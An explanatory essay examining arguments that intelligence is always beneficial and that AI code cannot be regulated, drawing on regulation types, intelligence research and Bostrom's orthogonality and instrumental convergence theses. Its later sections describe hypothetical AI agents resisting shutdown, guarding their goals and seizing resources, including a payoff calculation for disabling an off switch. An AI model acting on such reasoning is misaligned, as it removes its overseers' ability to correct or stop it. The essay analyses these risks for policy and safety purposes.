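# Two arguments against AI safety policy: that intelligence is always good and that code cannot be regulated

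## The two arguments and the policies they oppose

AI safety policy consists of laws and official rules that aim to reduce severe harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or people losing control of a system. Opponents of such rules often rely on two general arguments. The intelligence argument is that more intelligence is beneficial, so governments should not slow or restrict AI. The code argument is that AI is software or mathematics, so governments cannot regulate it or are not permitted to.

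Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, supplied material for both arguments in a written statement to the US Senate's second AI Insight Forum in October 2023. He praised intelligence and asked that open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and alter, stay unregulated. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted the forum, a meeting on AI innovation, with three other senators. Participants ranged from a director at the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, to the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, according to his office's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. About a week earlier, Andreessen had posted a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that denounced efforts to regulate technology, as Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

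Andreessen's statement asks Congress to leave code alone, which assumes that Congress could regulate it. The premise that AI is just code comes from his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the statement cites and which calls AI "a computer program like any other". The essay also says that AI "is math – code – computers", but that passage is about whether AI might decide to kill people, not about the reach of the law. AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes the passage at length.

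### The arguments in premises

The intelligence argument runs as follows:

1. Greater intelligence improves outcomes.
2. AI adds to the intelligence available in the world.
3. So AI improves outcomes.
4. Rules that slow or restrict AI reduce or delay that improvement.
5. So rules that slow or restrict AI do harm.

People who use the argument often leave line 4 unstated, but the conclusion about policy depends on it, because AI could be good for the world on balance while a particular rule held back only some harmful part of it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a fair version of the argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, though he rejects it. In this version, future AI will probably bring great benefits, so slowing research on AI capabilities would mean giving up extraordinary economic and social growth. Bengio accepts that the benefits may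 well come, but he objects that a rational decision has to count the risks as well.

The code argument is shorter:

1. AI is software, or mathematics that runs as software.
2. Law cannot control software, or may not.
3. So law cannot, or may not, control AI.
4. So rules on AI are futile, or illegitimate.

Line 2 makes two claims, joined by "or", that need quite different support. "Cannot" is a practical claim that a ban will fail because people can easily copy a file and send it across any border. "May not" is a claim about legal authority, and in the United States it usually rests on the constitutional protection of speech. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since a country's police could be able to trace every copy of a program while its judges forbid them to act on it.

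### Undesirable, impossible or impermissible

If the intelligence argument is correct, regulation is undesirable, whereas the code argument, if correct, makes it impossible or impermissible. A reply to one may therefore not answer the other. Comparing outcomes with and without regulation can show that it is worth having, and a rule that officials enforce and companies obey would show that it is possible. Whether it is permissible depends on constitutions and courts.

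In *We can't regulate AI*, Jang considers whether governments can regulate AI separately from whether they should. Jang responds to an objection related to the code argument, that politicians understand too little about AI to regulate it. Jang answers that the US Congress did not need to understand steam engines to require, in 1887, that railroad fares be "reasonable and just". The example addresses the worry about competence but not the worry about copying, because railroads can't be copied the way code can.

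Someone who makes the code argument can concede every danger that safety advocates describe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sorts the usual objections to AI risk by their form. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others deflect, which means they accept the problem but say that nobody should try to solve it, for instance because it is unsolvable. The "cannot" branch of the code argument is a deflection in Russell's sense. The intelligence argument is closer to a denial, at least when the person making it means that smarter systems will turn out well.

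The two arguments can conflict. If rules on AI are futile, they do not slow AI, so they cannot do the harm that the intelligence argument attributes to them. A person making both arguments can avoid this conflict by saying that rules would constrain only the companies that obey the law. This position is coherent and serious, but it gives up the claim that law cannot regulate software. The dispute then depends on how much of the field the law-abiding companies make up.

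### Strong and moderate forms

Both arguments come in a strong form and a moderate one.

| | Strong form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence argument | More intelligence always improves outcomes, so any rule that slows AI does harm. | More intelligence usually improves outcomes, so a rule that slows AI has a cost, and its benefits must exceed that cost. |
| Code argument | Law can never control software, or may never do so. | Law controls software only in part and at high cost, or may do so only within limits. |

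Views similar to the strong forms do appear in the literature. Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections to AI risk lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" and "Let the Smarter Beings Win", his labels for views that other people hold. But public opponents of AI rules tend to make more qualified claims. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng described AI as a general-purpose technology with many beneficial uses and referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". That is an estimate of the size of the risk, which better evidence could change. At the same forum in December 2023, Andreessen's partner Martin Casado argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the open scrutiny of open-source code makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary", which leaves room for rules that are not overbearing.

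Some supporters of the moderate code argument want more governance of AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a "pacing" problem, in which industry labs develop technology faster than politics can produce law. They add that traditional tools of government also fit AI badly, yet they call appropriate regulation increasingly urgent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the code argument's premise that AI systems are software, so people can replicate them without limit. It concludes that nobody should expect absolute control over all AI development, but that governing the frontier, where the most capable models are, is achievable.

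A single case in which a more capable system made things worse is enough to refute the strong argument that intelligence is always good, and a single law that works against a software company is enough to refute the strong argument that law can never control code. Neither case does much to refute the moderate forms, which allow for exceptions. The moderate forms are claims about how often and how much, so one can only test them against a particular rule, by asking what it would cost, what it would prevent, and how many developers would escape it. An opponent who defends only the moderate form therefore cannot dismiss all AI rules in advance.

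Some of the drawbacks of AI safety policy are real, whichever side one takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Proponents of the moderate version of the intelligence argument appeal to the first risk, and safety advocates to the second.

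### How developers make and release a model

Programmers write ordinary software as a series of instructions, but developers build today's leading AI models using deep learning, in which a model learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. They then combine it with an interface, filters and other software to make a product such as ChatGPT. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of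 dollars.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model. Engineers do not choose these numbers one by one, which complicates the comparison with "a computer program like any other". Bengio says that engineers design how the system learns but do not directly design its behaviour.

Developers choose how much access to give to their models. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send requests through an app or an API, which lets other programs query the model. The company can watch for misuse, fix faults for everyone and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Researchers can then study the model, small organisations can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But open weights also make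 safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall a release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which stops many casual users, but determined users will find copies elsewhere.

People often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers of such models withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. A request to exempt open-source code, read literally, therefore covers less than a request to exempt open-weight models. The difference matters in practice because in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering banning or limiting open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after coverage had focused on their absence, and that Anthropic did not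 sign.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Some laws set a compute threshold so that their duties apply only to the largest models. Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because it is, in the words of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." Excludable means that sellers can withhold it.

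This matters for the code argument because the software depends on hardware, which nobody can copy like a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how a government could use that dependence to see who is building what, steer resources towards safe uses, and enforce prohibitions. It also warns that this form of control will weaken as hardware and software improve, because a given capability will need less expensive equipment. Training compute has also become a rougher guide to capability, because by early 2026 developers were getting more of their gains from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

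### The main kinds of safety rule

"Regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in how much they constrain a developer. These are the main ones:

- Disclosure: developers must publish information about their models and how they manage severe risks.
- Testing: developers or outside evaluators must check a model for dangerous capabilities, often before release.
- Incident reports: developers must tell an authority when a system causes serious harm or comes close to it.
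- Audits: independent reviewers check whether a developer does what the law or its own safety policy requires.
- Liability: people whom a system injures can make the company pay for the damage.
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models.
- Bans: the law forbids a kind of system or practice, for good or until developers meet some condition.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, add mandatory registration of systems in an official record, and they question whether any of the usual proposals is technically and institutionally feasible. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* arranges the options by degree of constraint and puts California's SB 53, which it describes as a pure disclosure regime, at the light end. Having to publish a safety plan slows a company very little, so the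 moderate intelligence argument gives little reason to oppose the requirement.

Licensing is a harder case. It would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies and standards for evaluation before release. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) points out that these would take months or years to set up. Licensing could also burden developers with few resources the most and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. The US government has so far avoided making it mandatory. The Hoover Institution describes a presidential order of June 2026 that created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

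Some opponents of licensing favour product liability, another item on the list. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wants it to discipline AI companies in place of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, a company can release a model without prior approval but must pay if things go wrong, which suits people who think AI is usually beneficial. Liability is less useful against a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

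Bans are the most restrictive policies. Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded one on "artificial superintelligence", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). The moderate intelligence argument is strongest against bans, because banning something means losing its benefits along with its dangers, and supporters of a ban have to show that the dangers are larger.

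## The claim that more intelligence makes the world better

The intelligence argument starts from the premise that greater intelligence improves outcomes. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen writes that "the most validated core conclusion of social science" is that human intelligence improves a very broad range of life outcomes, including school results, job performance, income, health, long life, creativity, conflict resolution, parenting and life satisfaction. He also argues from history that people used their intelligence to create science, medicine, art and morality, and that without it we would still be subsistence farmers in mud huts. He puts the resulting rise in living standards at about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years.

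On this view, AI can augment human intelligence and so improve all of these outcomes further. Shin (2023) reports in *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks...* that Andreessen imagines a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist and political leader. He was still arguing in a June 2026 interview that AI will expand human capability and not replace it, according to the summary of Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026).

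In *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024), a letter to his newsletter's readers, Andrew Ng asks, "Are we better off with more, or less, intelligence in the world?" He answers that society is much better off with more, whether human or artificial. He was responding to people who had warned that AI might lead to human extinction. Ng concedes that people can use intelligence "for nefarious purposes", and that there are further questions about jobs, sharing the wealth and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. But he thinks a major driver of civilisation's progress has been people getting smarter and more educated. He also argues that human intelligence is expensive, because it costs a lot to raise and train a doctor or a tutor, and that AI could make intelligence cheap for everyone.

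More recent statements are similar. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, "and good governance", people could in theory have anything else. Vice President JD Vance talked about opportunity more than intelligence at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

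Ng, Altman and Andreessen all hold that more intelligence usually makes things better, but none of them claims that it always does. Ng allows for misuse, Altman adds a condition about governance, and Andreessen writes that intelligence improves a broad range of outcomes. Evidence for their shared view therefore has to show how much more intelligence helps, and whom.

### Three things called intelligence

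The word "intelligence" has at least three meanings in these statements. One is a trait that varies between people, which psychologists define as a general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, and estimate with IQ tests. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, distinguishes this ability from knowledge and skill, which a person has already learned.

Intelligence can also mean a society's stock of knowledge and skill, which is held in books, tools, institutions and trained people. This stock can grow enormously while the people themselves stay much the same. The word can also refer to the capability of a machine that, unlike a library, acts by itself, such as an AI agent that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

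Andreessen's case moves through all three. The social science concerns the trait, because it compares people who score higher with people who score lower. The history mostly concerns the stock. Human brains have changed very little in 4,000 years, so differences in innate ability cannot explain why people now have antibiotics. The conclusion concerns machines. The word "augment" suggests that AI will add to what people can do while people go on deciding what to do. That fairly describes a tutor or an assistant, but it fits an agent less well the more the agent decides for itself.

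Ng moves from one sense of intelligence to another through a definition. *The World Needs More Intelligence* defines intelligence as "the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions", which combines the trait and the stock and could apply equally to a machine. If "good" means good for everyone, then more intelligence is beneficial by definition, but nobody could use intelligence for nefarious purposes, and Ng accepts that people do. So "good" has to mean effective at getting what the decision-maker wants, which leaves open whether anyone else gains.

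### Intelligence and individual lives

Andreessen is right that the research on intelligence is extensive. For his dissertation, Strenze gathered meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on intelligence and some three dozen outcomes, using the largest available for each. The figures for education, occupation and income come from his own 2007 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. A correlation of 1 means that test scores predict an outcome perfectly, and 0 means that they do not predict it at all.

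| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | .56 | 59 |
| Job performance, as supervisors rate it | .53 | 425 |
| Occupational attainment | .43 | 45 |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | .33 | 14 |
| Income | .20 | 31 |
| Creativity | .17 | 447 |
| Negotiation success | .07 | 5 |
| Happiness | .05 | 19 |
| Counterproductive behaviour at work | –.02 | 35 |
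| Reoffending, among people with a criminal record | –.07 | 32 |

The figures at the top are large by the standards of social science. Strenze cites a review that found an average correlation of .21 in social psychology. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with variation in test scores, which is about 31% for education, 18% for occupation and 4% for income. Parental income predicts a person's income as well as intelligence does, with the same correlation of .20.

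Later work has lowered the estimated correlation between intelligence and job performance. The earlier estimate comes from 1980s research, and a well-known 1998 review put it at .51. Sackett and colleagues revised that to .31 in 2022, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), using only data from this century, arrived at .22. The revision is contested, though neither side thinks the true figure is zero. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that the lower estimates ignore how complex each job is and don't correct for range restriction. Employers tend to hire people who score well, so a study of employees misses most of the low scorers, and this shrinks the correlation.

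The evidence is strong for health. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which each standard deviation of intelligence, about 15 IQ points, was associated with a 24% lower risk of death over the period of study. Scotland provides an unusually good test because it tested the intelligence of almost all its eleven-year-olds in 1947. Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, linked the scores of 65,765 of them to death records up to 2015. Higher scorers were less likely to die of heart disease, stroke, respiratory disease and dementia. Among cancers, the link held only for those related to smoking, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from how people behave.

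Andreessen's list also includes life satisfaction, but the evidence for that is weak. Besides Strenze's .05 for happiness, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reports that gifted young people are on average no more satisfied with their lives than others. *Cognitive Function in Childhood and Lifetime Cognitive Change*, which pools four groups totaling over 8,000 older people, finds a small benefit. Each additional standard deviation of childhood intelligence was associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation more wellbeing, and less after adjustment for neuroticism.

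Strenze sets out three explanations for why intelligence goes with success, and they differ on whether intelligence is the cause. The psychometric explanation is that able people solve life's problems better. The environmental explanation is that a good home produces both high scores and success. The credentialist explanation is that the scores themselves help people succeed, because colleges and employers select on tests. One American study found a stronger link between scores and income in states where employers do more testing. Strenze concludes that all three play some part, since intelligence still predicts success after researchers control for parents' education, occupation and income, and family background still predicts success after they control for intelligence. Much of the effect of intelligence seems to come through schooling. In *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, education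 accounted for virtually all of the effect of childhood intelligence on later income and occupational status.

### Relative advantage and gains to others

The individual evidence only compares people with one another, and this limit matters more for the argument than the size of any correlation. If everyone's score rose by 15 points, every correlation in the table would stay the same, because adding a constant to a variable does not change its correlations. So the correlations alone cannot show what would happen if the world had more intelligence, which is what Ng asks.

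Some of the benefits of intelligence are relative. A selective university has a fixed number of places and a company has one chief executive, so when a cleverer applicant is chosen, someone else misses out. Strenze acknowledges this, writing that "a study of success is a study of social inequality". Intelligence correlates most strongly with education and occupation, where one person's success is partly another's failure.

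Other benefits of intelligence are not relative. A person can live longer without making others worse off, and a surgeon who makes fewer mistakes mainly helps patients. Strenze cites evidence that work teams with more intelligent members do better work, and that countries whose pupils score higher on tests such as PISA have faster economic growth. These findings concern whole groups, so they come closer to Ng's question. But tests such as PISA measure what pupils have learned at school, which belongs more to the stock of knowledge than to intelligence as a trait, and countries also differ in many other ways that affect growth.

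How much society gains also depends on what work able people do. Strenze describes economic research that contrasts occupations thought to create wealth, like engineering, with others thought to add little, like law. If a country's brightest graduates all spend their careers litigating against each other, they may each do very well without making the country richer. Economists cannot say how large this effect is because nobody has a good measure of how productive an occupation is. Strenze also studied whether economies grow faster when intelligent people hold the more complex jobs, and found a weak effect in data he calls far from ideal.

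The table also shows little sign that intelligence makes people behave better towards others. Its correlation with counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft and sabotage, is close to zero. The correlation with reoffending is slightly better, but it comes from people who have already offended, so it is weak evidence about who commits crimes in the first place.

### Intelligence and cooperation

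Experiments on cooperation give the premise some of its best support because they measure how intelligent people treat each other. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating can be the better strategy because each can punish the other later for defecting.

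Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that American universities ran between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, a college admission test. This suggests that more intelligent groups may cooperate more, but the scores are school averages, not the players' own, and schools with high scores also differ from others in wealth and many other ways.

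Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, dealt with that problem by sorting the players themselves. They recruited 792 university students for a set of experiments. In the main one, students took a test of abstract reasoning, and two days later the experimenters grouped high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers, without telling them why. In each round, two players who both cooperated got 48 points each, and two who both defected got 25 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the other with 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so players could expect three more on average. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 points immediately but risked losing 23 points in each later round.

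Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. Over the session, the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed around 40%. Proto and colleagues trace the gap to small lapses that accumulated. Low scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, taking the 2 points and losing the partner's trust. In games without this temptation to take a short-term gain, the two groups did about equally well.

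In these games, the benefits of intelligence also spread to other players. When sessions mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among both and their earnings drew closer together over time, which is evidence against the worry that the high scorers were exploiting the low scorers. Proto and colleagues estimate that a student of any given ability earned 3 to 4 points less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one.

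Higher intelligence seems to have helped people see and stick to the profitable strategy, rather than simply making them nicer. In the main experiment, that strategy happened to be good for everyone. When the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers, where it rose. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right.

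Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less when they were told about each other's intelligence. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less intelligent. In a different game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force their preferred outcome, although they gave way when the payoffs were more unequal. The gap between a person and a much more capable machine would be larger and more obvious than the gaps between these human volunteers.

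Researchers have run similar games with language models. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everybody, and a player earns the most in a single round by keeping their money and sharing in what the others put in. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play one round in a group of four. Prompting the model to reason through five or six steps first cut its rate of cooperation by about 60%, and with 15 steps it cooperated in only a third of trials. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in such games. A newer model than GPT-4o might play differently. Still, the result fits the human one, since in both cases better reasoning brought behaviour closer to what the rules reward, which was cooperation in the repeated game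 and selfishness in the single round.

### Skill in the historical record

Andreessen also argues from history. His figure of 10,000-fold is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of world income per person, which show a rise of perhaps ten to twenty times over the last two thousand years, nearly all of it since 1800. Total output has grown far more because the population has grown, and income figures miss the value of new goods such as antibiotics. But his argument does not depend on the exact number, and hardly anyone disputes that knowledge and skill have made human life much longer and richer.

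The same skill has also made people better at doing harm, and sometimes one person has used it for both good and harm. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the company BASF, turned it into an industrial process, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed about half of the world's people. During the First World War the process also supplied Germany with nitrates for explosives after a British blockade cut off imports from Chile. Haber also directed Germany's use of poison gas and supervised its first large chlorine attack, near Ypres in April 1915. The chlorine did not come from the ammonia process, but both projects depended on Haber's talent and a first-rate chemical industry, which could serve whichever aim the government had.

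Smallpox is a similar case. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign that eradicated the disease, and it donated vaccine to the campaign. Meanwhile, its biological weapons programme produced the virus by the ton, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected in 1992.

Intelligent people can also cause harm without intending to. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades, and the refrigerants known as CFCs. CFCs were safer than the toxic and flammable gases they replaced, but they turned out to damage the ozone layer. Other chemists worked that out in 1974, so intelligence helped to find the problem as well as to create it. Getting the world to stop making CFCs then took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

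A defender of the moderate premise can accept all of this and reply that even Haber's chemistry looks like a large net gain, since poison gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War and fertiliser feeds billions. This is a good reply, but it depends on no single harm having yet been large enough to cancel the benefits, and the history of nuclear weapons shows that this was partly luck. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A good record so far is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes than about everyday benefits, because people can look back on that record only if they have avoided the worst catastrophes.

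### From people to machines

The human evidence supports a moderate version of the premise. Among people, more ability and much more knowledge have brought large average gains, and a good part of those gains has gone to others. But all of this evidence comes from people living under conditions they rarely notice. They need food, sleep and company, most of them care about someone else, and they are subject to laws. Most importantly, they are roughly equal in power. Even a brilliant person has one body and about as many hours as everyone else, needs other people's cooperation to get much done, and can be outvoted, sued or arrested. Ng's examples of expensive intelligence are a doctor and a tutor, and patients can trust a doctor they don't know partly because a medical board can take away the doctor's licence.

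When a person uses AI as a tool, many of these conditions still hold, because someone with ordinary human needs is responsible for what happens. Extending the human evidence to this case is fairly natural, although the assumption of equal power is less plausible if a tool gives one person the abilities of a thousand experts. Most of the conditions are missing when a machine acts by itself. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a LessWrong post that shared Jones's result, already warned that the sample covered only humans and so had no implications for AI systems that do not share our motivations.

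The argument therefore needs another premise to apply to such machines. One possibility is that people will stay in control of them, so that machine intelligence remains an extension of human intelligence, as Andreessen assumes when he talks about augmentation. Another is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have good goals of its own accord. The orthogonality thesis contradicts this second premise, since it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Research on humans doesn't settle the question, because all the people studied started with human goals.

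## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

A machine that acts on its own will reliably do good only if it has good aims. Developers can try to give it such aims and check whether they have succeeded, but this work is slow and uncertain. The strong intelligence argument rests on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good aims without help, which would make this work unnecessary.

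### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), contradicts the assumption that greater intelligence brings better goals. It holds that a mind with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else.

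Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. That skill can serve almost any end. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule of a chess program, the program will look for losing moves as skilfully as it used to look for winning ones. Bostrom's own examples are an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi and one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

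*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later defence of the thesis, compares it with David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. It also suggests using the word "efficiency" instead of "intelligence", which has too many connotations. This makes the disagreement clearer, since few people would assume that a very efficient machine must be kind.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent any particular goal could still be hard in practice. So the thesis implies that a machine's extreme intelligence isn't enough to show that its goals are good, but it doesn't imply that they are bad. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect the first superintelligent machines to be benevolent, because their developers had trained and tested them well.

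Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This looked more plausible in 2012 than it does now. Developers train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models can discuss human values in detail. Producing one that cared only about pi would take deliberate effort, but a system can describe human values without pursuing them.

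### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a goal that sounds harmless could still be dangerous. Some things are useful for nearly every goal, so agents with very different goals have reasons to seek them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

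The agent that calculates pi will produce more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it might then stop calculating pi, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. These reasons apply even if the agent has no ambition and does not hate people.

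An agent has reason to resist shutdown when it expects to achieve more of its goal by doing so. Suppose it expects to achieve an amount V of its goal if it keeps running and a smaller amount U if someone switches it off, which has probability p. Disabling the switch then gains it p × (V − U) on average. If disabling the switch also sets the agent back by C, through effort or the risk of getting caught, it has a reason to do so whenever p × (V − U) is greater than C. The content of the goal affects only the size of these numbers.

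The same calculation shows what developers can do about it. They can raise C by monitoring the agent closely. They can shrink V − U by giving it short tasks, so that it loses little by stopping. They can also try to give it a goal that includes accepting shutdown, so that U is at least as large as V.

Bostrom describes these as tendencies that depend on circumstances. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may find that seizing resources is not worthwhile, and an agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it. But even a modest goal can be unsafe. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

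He also warns against relying on good behaviour that is only a means to an end, because it could stop when circumstances change. People in the prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated less when another round was less likely. An AI that cooperates only because it needs people could likewise cooperate less once it no longer needed them.

### Whether a superintelligent agent would discover moral truth

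Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, a more intelligent agent might discover moral truths, as it might discover mathematical ones. The argument from there to good behaviour has several steps:

1. Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who understands a moral truth is motivated to act on it.
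4. That motivation would outweigh the agent's other goals.
5. Acting on the moral truth would be good for people.
6. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would act in ways that are good for people.

Many philosophers accept line 1. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Line 2 is plausible if line 1 is true, though Bostrom points out that fully understanding moral facts might require a faculty that even a superb planner lacks.

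Line 3 is more doubtful. Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, and philosophers still disagree about this. Bostrom's position does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, as many people do when they knowingly do wrong, and that would make line 4 false.

Line 5 deserves more attention than it gets. A moral realist can't assume that the true morality is convenient for humans. If it gives equal weight to all pleasure and suffering, for example, an agent that followed it might decide that the resources people use could support far more happiness in some other kind of mind.

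The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That is high enough to take seriously, but far from the guarantee the strong intelligence argument requires.

### Whether an agent that can reason about ethics would revise its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in 2021 while criticising the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. They reduced that argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

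Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence covers everything people can think about, including ethics. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, realise that it would be wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips, and choose something better.

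Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also work out that killing all humans is bad.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about ethics, since by definition it can think about anything people can. He thinks it might sometimes reflect on its final goal too, though he considers it an open question how often. But he expects it to change that goal only rarely.

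His reason is that an agent needs some standard to compare goals by. Suppose an AI that maximises paperclips considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It still has its original goal, so it judges the alternatives by how many paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would usually produce fewer, so it sticks with paperclips. Häggström describes one kind of exception, in which a more powerful AI offers the first AI a mountain of paperclips if it adopts a new goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses. The first AI would then switch, but only because switching would lead to more paperclips.

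Häggström answers the Go example in a similar way. The AI can consider the idea that killing people is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the idea is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false ideas. He admits that this answer depends on what "bad" means. If the word has an objective meaning, the dispute returns to moral realism, which he leaves partly unsettled.

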